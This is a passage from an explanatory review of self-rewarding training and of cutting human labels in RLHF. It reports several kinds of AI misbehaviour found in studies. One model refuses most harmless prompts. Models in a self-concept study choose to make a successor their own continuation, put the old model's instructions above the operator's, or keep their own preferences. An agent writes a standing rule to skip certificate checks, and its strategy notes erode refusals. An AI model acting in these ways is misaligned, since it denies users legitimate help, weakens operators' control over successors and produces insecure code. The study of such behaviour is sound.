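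Safety scores rose in the first cycle for all four models. Llama 3.2 3B went from 0.62 to 0.67, Llama 3.1 8B from 0.63 to 0.71, and Mistral 7B from 0.56 to 0.60. Meditron 8B, a version of Llama with extra training on medical text, gained the most, going from 0.57 to 0.81. But the share of harmless prompts that Meditron refused or hedged on also rose, from 17% to 79%.

Meditron's score looks good partly because refusing a harmful prompt always earns a full point. About three-quarters of the prompts are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.75, higher than the other three models after their first cycle. Nghiem and colleagues therefore track wrongful refusals separately and use both numbers to choose between versions.

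Over the remaining cycles, safety scores kept rising and then levelled off. The models differed in how reliably they judged their own responses. Llama 3.2 3B's judgements stayed close to GPT-4o-mini's throughout, while Mistral consistently rated itself as safer than GPT-4o-mini did, and Meditron underestimated how often it was refusing. These tendencies were roughly visible before training, when the researchers compared the original models' judgements with GPT-4o-mini's on 2,000 prompts. A developer could make that comparison cheaply before letting a seed model judge itself. Using Llama 3.2 3B as an outside judge for the two less reliable models partly corrected their errors but introduced some of its own.

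This is encouraging evidence that self-judging can improve refusals over several rounds, and most of Zhu and colleagues' models improved on safety questions too. But in both experiments the training aimed at safety. Nghiem and colleagues also supplied the harm labels, which human reviewers had checked, so the model never had to decide whether a request was acceptable. Neither experiment, nor any other self-judging result described here, tested how refusals change when a model spends several rounds rewarding itself for helpfulness on everyday requests, as in the original loop. Researchers could test this simply by repeating the original recipe and measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests after every round.

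The measurement would need some care. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) finds that models used as safety judges share a blind spot, and concludes that audits should not rely on those judges. GPT-4o-mini's judgements agreed well with the researchers' labels on 200 medical answers from the original models, but training against one judge could produce answers that another misjudges in the same way.

### Watching for drift

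A developer could instead let the model keep improving and stop it when its behaviour moves too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor for this and tried it with Qwen3 8B on 63 coding problems, 63 questions about common misconceptions and 63 school maths problems. The model works on each task for up to 20 cycles, which suggests that it repeatedly revises its answers rather than being retrained.

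After each cycle, the monitor computes a drift index from four kinds of change. Changes in meaning count most, with a weight of 0.38, followed by changes in the statistical distribution of the output (0.29), its structure (0.21) and its vocabulary (0.12). The researchers fitted these weights to human judgements of whether an output had drifted, so the monitor also relies on human input. The process is supposed to stop if drift passes a threshold of 0.44, if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if an answer breaks all the rules for its task. It also stops when quality has barely changed for three cycles.

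Average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 on coding and from 0.69 to 0.81 on maths, with no rule violations. On truthfulness it rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, with 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. This is modest evidence that a model can improve its work on checkable tasks without changing its outputs much, and that truthfulness is harder to maintain than valid code.

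The experiment provides very little evidence about refusals because none of its three benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models kept steady scores on one of them, GSM8K, while becoming willing to answer almost anything. The index also measures change, including improvement, rather than harm. The approach could be extended by adding harmful requests to the monitored tasks, since a switch from refusing to complying would presumably show up as a large change in meaning. But Sahoo and colleagues have not shown that it would detect a gradual loss of refusals early enough.

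It is also unclear how often the monitor stopped anything. The paper reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did, and only the second figure matches its count of 173 out of 189. It also reports 3,780 cycles in total, which is exactly 20 per task and would mean that no task stopped early.

Few studies in this area repeat the whole process to see whether a result holds. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. About 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to choose it, but only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns. The paper covers evaluation in general. A single good run is especially weak evidence of safety, because a developer needs to know how bad the worst run could be.

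### What one model passes on to the next

Lost refusals and collapse are changes that appear during training, but a trait can also pass from one model to another largely unchanged. Cloud and colleagues (2026) call one form of this subliminal learning. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, produces seemingly unrelated data, such as number sequences or code. A student trained on those data picks up the preference.

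Subliminal learning needs a teacher that already has the trait, whereas in progressive misalignment the original teacher refused all the training requests. For a self-rewarding loop, subliminal learning is more of a concern when developers build the seed model, because they often use other models to write or select training examples. If a model can pass on a trait through a list of numbers, reading the examples may not be enough to find it.

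Unsafe behaviour can also pass from one version of a system to the next through written instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent rewrote another's instructions. The researchers planted tasks that were easier to complete without checking a website's security certificate, and the first agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. Shao and colleagues found that written notes could also weaken refusals. In their experiment, a 480-billion-parameter coding assistant collected strategies from its own past work over three rounds. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54% of requests for risky code, down from 99%, although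 its weights had not changed.

Someone could read and delete these instructions and notes, but a preference in the weights about what the next model should be like would be harder to find. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether such preferences can arise from the way a model describes itself. They fine-tuned five released open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version was trained to use "I" for its weights, and others for a single running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. They filtered the dialogues so that none expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

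In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor on its operator's instructions and will retire. It can train the successor as its own continuation, as an independent model that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as one that follows the operator. The table shows the average choices.

| What the model learned that "I" means | Own continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
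|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| One running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The change was large only where the successor could count as the same "I". A more capable successor has different weights and runs as a different process, but it can belong to the same model family or share the same goal. In another scenario, the models could adjust the successor's training data, and 67% to 88% of the time they increased the share that taught their own idea of "I".

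The models only picked from written options in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version once, so the results do not show that any model would act this way. A self-rewarding model has some influence over its successor because it writes and grades the training data, but it never faces an explicit choice like this one. The models without the extra training were not entirely neutral either. In a third scenario, they had to choose whether the successor should keep the current model's preferences or receive different ones, and they could not leave the decision to the operator. They chose to keep their own preferences 98% of the time.

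## Where human labels can be cut and where they are still used

Yuan and colleagues kept a few thousand human labels for their seed model and then had the model judge its own responses. Other developers cut human labels at different points in training and ask people for other input, such as written principles, problems with known answers, example answers or a small number of comparisons. Several of these methods save less human work than they appear to.

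### Principles in place of comparisons

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels showing which answers were harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, they describe replacing those labels with 16 written principles. One principle is to prefer whichever of two answers a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

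The assistant first answered a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, criticized its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, it recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and wrote a new answer advising against it. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model, usually a base model, judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements, and the rest was ordinary RLHF.

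People still did a lot of the work. The assistant that wrote and revised the answers had already been through RLHF for helpfulness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the researchers wrote worked examples of the judge's task. The abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, which is true only of harmlessness.

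Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models found them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison put the models trained on human labels at some disadvantage. They had learned from people who chose the more harmless answer even if it was evasive, but for the new test the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection.

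Developers can also change written principles by editing a sentence, whereas existing human labels still reflect the criteria people used when making them. When some of the models became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They had chosen the principles ad hoc for research and thought a wider group of people should redevelop them.

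In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, labelled either by people or by the largest version of Google's PaLM 2. The seed was the smallest PaLM 2, fine-tuned but not trained with RLHF. To reduce the AI labeller's bias towards answers in one position, they showed it each pair in both orders.

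Human raters preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the seed's 73% of the time, and preferred the RLAIF model's to the seed's 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. On a third task, they rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the seed. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

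In another version, a model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the seed model itself was the judge. Raters preferred the trained policy to the seed 66% of the time, which is stronger evidence from human raters for self-judging than the original self-rewarding experiment provides. However, the judge stayed frozen while the policy changed, so the result does not show what happens when a judge trains on its own scores.

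Some of these gains may come from longer answers, which both RLHF and RLAIF produced. When the researchers adjusted for length, both models still beat the seed, but neither method showed a meaningful improvement on a fourth dataset.

### Checked answers and human examples

A program can check some answers by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running code against tests, as in the training of Olmo 3's RL-Zero models. Liu and colleagues include training on such verifiable rewards among the recent extensions of RLHF. People don't have to compare answers, but someone still has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers.

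R-Zero, a system from 2025, tries to do without human-written problems and answers too. One copy of a base model invents maths problems, and another copy tries to solve them. The first copy gets the highest reward for problems on which the second copy's answers agree with one another about half the time. Since nobody has worked out the correct answers, the system treats the most common answer as correct. A program can check whether a new solution matches that answer, but this tests agreement rather than correctness, so it has the same weakness as the majority voting in He and colleagues' experiments. In the developers' tests, the majority answers became less accurate as the problems got harder.

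Absolute-Zero, whose safety scores fell in Shao and colleagues' tests, has a better check because it runs the code it proposes. This method works for code but not for judging a story, since a program can count the 300 words in a frog story but can't tell whether the story is good.

For tasks like the frog story, developers can use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model judge applies to an answer. Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. One criterion for the frog story might be that the frog's wisdom affects the plot. The method is similar to Constitutional AI, except that the criteria can be specific to one prompt. Someone still has to decide what makes the story good, or trust a model to decide.

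SPIN, which Yuan and colleagues contrasted with their own method, keeps people's example answers but drops their comparisons between answers. In each round, the model writes its own answer to each example prompt, and a loss much like DPO's trains it to favour the person's answer over its own. If the model's answers became indistinguishable from the examples, the updates would cancel out on average.

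The main SPIN experiment started from a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and took its example answers from the same set. Average accuracy on six benchmarks with fixed answers rose from about 58% to 63% without any new labels. ChatGPT wrote the answers in UltraChat, although the paper describes the method as learning from human data. The result is good evidence that a model can learn more from demonstrations it has already seen, but it does not measure how much human writing a developer needs.

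### Getting by with fewer labels

A developer can collect fewer human comparisons and have a reward model label the remaining pairs. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of the labels in a dataset, then had it label the others and trained it on those labels.

The researchers kept only labels the model was confident about. At first, the model had to give one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. A pair scored 62% and 41% would pass, but a pair scored 95% and 60% would not, because both answers look good. Once the model had learned from the clearer cases, they also used pairs like the second if the scores were far enough apart.

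The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human choices between two answers in a conversation or two summaries.

| Task and model | 15% of labels | Same 15%, plus self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Conversation, Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation, Llama 2 13B | 59.5% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
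| Summaries, Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 13B | 63.2% | 69.2% | 71.3% |

Leaving out 85% of the human labels lowered scores by at most about two points, and Mistral did slightly better without them. The improvement over the first column is harder to interpret because the reward models in that column were not much better than chance, and the later training compared answers in pairs instead of classifying each one as good or bad. Huang and colleagues say that comparing pairs consistently improves performance, so some of the gain may come from that change rather than from the extra labels.

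Developers can also drop more labels when the labels are repetitive. On a set of StackOverflow answers, Llama 3 8B reached 69% before any self-labelling, whether it had 15% of the labels or all of them, so the other 85% added nothing for self-labelling to replace.

Huang and colleagues then used the self-labelled reward models to train policies with PPO. On the conversation data, these policies beat the fine-tuned models they started from, and the Mistral policy slightly beat one trained with a reward model that had the full set of labels. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so only the reward models' accuracy was checked against human judgments.

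Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used even fewer labels. They started with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B seed that had not been through RLHF and trained it with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They then ran three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. For each prompt the model wrote two answers, and the one with the higher DPO-implied reward was labeled as better. The method gave less weight to the labels that the model in training was least confident about.

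The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7.6% to 15.4%. The ordinary win rate rose by about 16 points, so roughly half of that gain disappears after adjusting for length. Kim and colleagues report better results than training on all of UltraFeedback's labels. GPT-4 produced those labels, though the paper calls them human, and a version of GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval. The experiment shows that a model can extend a small set of labels to new prompts. It doesn't show whether this would work as well with human labels, which are noisier and may reflect preferences that differ from GPT-4's.

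Labels from experts are especially expensive, so a method that needs few of them would be useful in medicine or law. *GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trained a base or lightly fine-tuned model on 3,000 preference pairs. For each pair, the model writes several chains of reasoning and ranks them by its own uncertainty. The ranking favours chains where the model is uncertain at a few key steps but confident in its final answer, on the theory that it has considered alternatives before settling on one.

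On 500 medical examples, the trained model agreed with experts' preferences 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary reward model followed by PPO, a difference of about 28 examples. All the methods had the same small amount of preference data, so this direct comparison with expert judgement shows which method learned most from few labels. It doesn't show how much more labels would have helped. A model can also reason its way to a wrong answer and be confident in it, and this kind of score would reward it for doing so.

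### Sending people the hard cases

People can label the cases that a model is likely to get wrong, rather than a random fraction of the data. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model first labels all the pairs according to written instructions. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use its scores to find pairs that the first model probably labelled wrongly. People relabel those pairs, and the process repeats. The method is meant for companies where only in-house experts know the data well enough to correct the model.

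Having people relabel only the hard pairs could save a lot of work. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI judge labels 9,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones. It labels 95% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones correctly, so it makes 450 mistakes on easy pairs and 400 on hard ones. People would correct about 85 mistakes by relabeling 1,000 pairs chosen at random, but 400 by relabeling the 1,000 hard pairs.

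The other 450 mistakes remain in pairs that look easy. In the missing-person example, a judge that treated the 24-hour myth as true could give confident labels to every pair that mentioned it, and no person would review those pairs. Choosing cases for human review by the model's own uncertainty helps least with mistakes the model shares with its judge.

A developer can also choose which answers to compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judges who compared 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their best method approximates how informative a comparison will be as p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. An even match scores 0.25, and a match with a 90% favourite scores 0.09. After each set of comparisons, the method updates its estimates and chooses new pairs.

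This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. That is a big reduction, but the experiment used neither human judges nor a language model. Every simulated item had a true score, so even a close comparison gave noisy information about a real difference. Human judges may have no preference between the items in the closest pairs, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues found in existing labels. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, while the simulation only had to rank a fixed list.

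### Correcting a biased judge with a small sample

Human labels can also measure how wrong an AI judge is. For this purpose the labeled sample should be random, because a set of hard cases would make the judge look worse than it is.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's answers to an old one's. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and favours the new model in 70% of them. For a separate random sample of 300 pairs, the developer gets both an AI label and a human label. Only the AI favours the new model in 15% of these pairs, and only the person does in 5%.

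The AI judge therefore overstates the new model's win rate by 10 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 60%. The 300 human labels are much more useful for measuring this error than for adding to the 10,000 AI labels, because the combined rate would still be 69.7%.

To see how precise the corrected rate is, let a be the share of pairs that only the AI counts as wins and b the share that only the person does. Each of the 300 pairs contributes a correction of −1, +1 or 0. The average correction is b − a, and its square averages a + b, so the variance of one correction is a + b − (a − b)². The two samples are separate, so their variances add:

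$$\hat p=0.70+(b-a),\qquad \text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{10{,}000}+\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{300}$$

With human labels alone, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by the number of labels, so dividing p(1 − p) by the variance above gives the number of human labels needed for the same precision. The table compares this judge with a more accurate one.

| | Less accurate judge | More accurate judge |
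|---|---|---|
| AI favours the new model, person does not | 15% | 3% |
| Person favours the new model, AI does not | 5% | 1% |
| Corrected win rate, p | 60% | 68% |
| Variance from the 10,000 AI labels | 0.000021 | 0.000021 |
| Variance from the 300 corrections | 0.19 / 300 = 0.000633 | 0.0396 / 300 = 0.000132 |
| Total variance | 0.000654 | 0.000153 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.2176 |
| Equivalent number of human labels | about 367 | about 1,420 |

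With the less accurate judge, adding 10,000 AI labels to the 300 human labels improves precision only as much as 67 more human labels would. Even an unlimited number of AI labels would give only the precision of about 379 human labels. A more accurate judge helps far more, giving the same 300 human labels the precision of about 1,420.

If the AI judge is bad enough, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. If the two kinds of disagreement were 25% and 15%, the corrected rate would again be 60%, but it would be only as precise as an estimate from 182 human labels. The developer would do better to use just the 300 human labels.

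Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same kind of correction to training. Their main method starts with the average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the error that the AI labels introduce:

$$\hat L=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{AI only}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{both}}w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

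Here ℓ is the DPO loss for a pair, ẑ is the AI's label, z is the person's label, and N and n are the numbers of pairs in the two sets. The weight w is the probability that the model that wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set would write both answers in the pair, divided by the same probability for the model that wrote the answers in the human-labelled set. If one model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

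In a self-rewarding loop, the model that writes the answers changes every round, so human labels from earlier rounds would have to be reweighted to match the current model's answers. These weights can become extreme. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a few such answers could dominate the reweighted sample. Collecting a small new sample of human labels each round would avoid this problem.

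Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Apart from a term for errors in the weights, the part that depends on the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is how often the AI and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. As in the win-rate example, a better judge makes each human label more useful. Cutting disagreement from 20% to 4% tightens this part of the limit as much as collecting five times as many human labels.

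To test the method, the researchers took datasets with human labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge, and restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. For the last row of the table, they replaced the flipped labels with those of a weak Qwen judge and the human labels with those of a stronger one. The stronger judge also did the final evaluation.

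| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the performance lost to the bad labels. But random flips are not much like the bias of a real judge, which might favour long answers every time. The weak Qwen judge is more realistic, since it agreed with the stronger one only 62% of the time, and with its labels the correction recovered a smaller share of the lost performance.

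The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the correct fifth of the labels. That baseline would be useful because the judges in these tests disagreed with the correct labels about 40% of the time. In the win-rate example, a judge with that error rate made the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Training is more complicated than estimating a percentage, so the AI labels may still have helped here, but these results do not show how much.

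### What developers do now

In 2026, a developer can train a competitive open model without asking anyone to rank its answers. Ettinger and colleagues made the preference pairs for Olmo 3 without human rankings. For many pairs, they took one answer from a large Qwen3 model and another from a much smaller one, and marked the large model's answer as better without having a model judge them. For some chat data, they used a model judge.

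Human preferences may still have influenced these pairs through the models that wrote the answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained a reward model on human preference data and used it in the last stage of training its larger models. If Olmo 3 learned to imitate the style of those answers, it may have learned some of what Alibaba's labellers liked. This influence is more direct than Llama 2-Chat's on the original self-rewarding loop, because Llama 2-Chat supplied only prompts.

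It is harder to tell how companies use human labels when they do not release their training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI among the models' training techniques. When Wen and colleagues tested unsupervised labels on a Claude model that year, they compared them with "production-grade" human labels, which suggests that Anthropic still had a use for human labels.

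In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, far longer than the 16 principles of 2022. The company says Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers. People at the company wrote most of the document, so their judgement affects many labels they never see. The company has not said what share of Claude's preference data comes from these rankings.

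Developers also need labels, separate from those they train on, to find out whether training has worked. Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 human comparisons just to test their models, even though they aimed to reduce human labelling. Lee and colleagues relied on human raters for all their main results. In later studies of label reduction, models often judge the results too. Kim and colleagues' main results depend on a model judge, as do Xia and colleagues' results for summaries and dialogue.

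Cutting human labels from evaluation is risky. A biased judge used in training can make a model worse, but a separate human test may catch the problem. If a similar judge also evaluates the model, the bias can look like an improvement. A few hundred human labels are often enough to check a win rate, as the example above shows, while training a reward model usually takes many thousands. The evaluation also has to cover the right behaviour, since the models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment lost their refusals while their maths scores held steady.

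Some evaluations need people for their expertise. The Claude 4 system card describes tests in which biology experts questioned the model to see whether it could help someone make a weapon. A model judge could grade the answers, but an expert would still need to check whether the judge had missed something dangerous.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the largest developers have reduced their total human labelling. OpenAI published the number of prompts its contractors labelled for InstructGPT, and Meta published the number of annotations behind Llama 2-Chat. The Claude 4 system card gives no such count, and it does not say what share of the preference labels came from models or how often people disagreed with those labels when they checked them. A reader who had that disagreement rate and the size of the human sample could use the calculation above to estimate how much the AI labels were worth.
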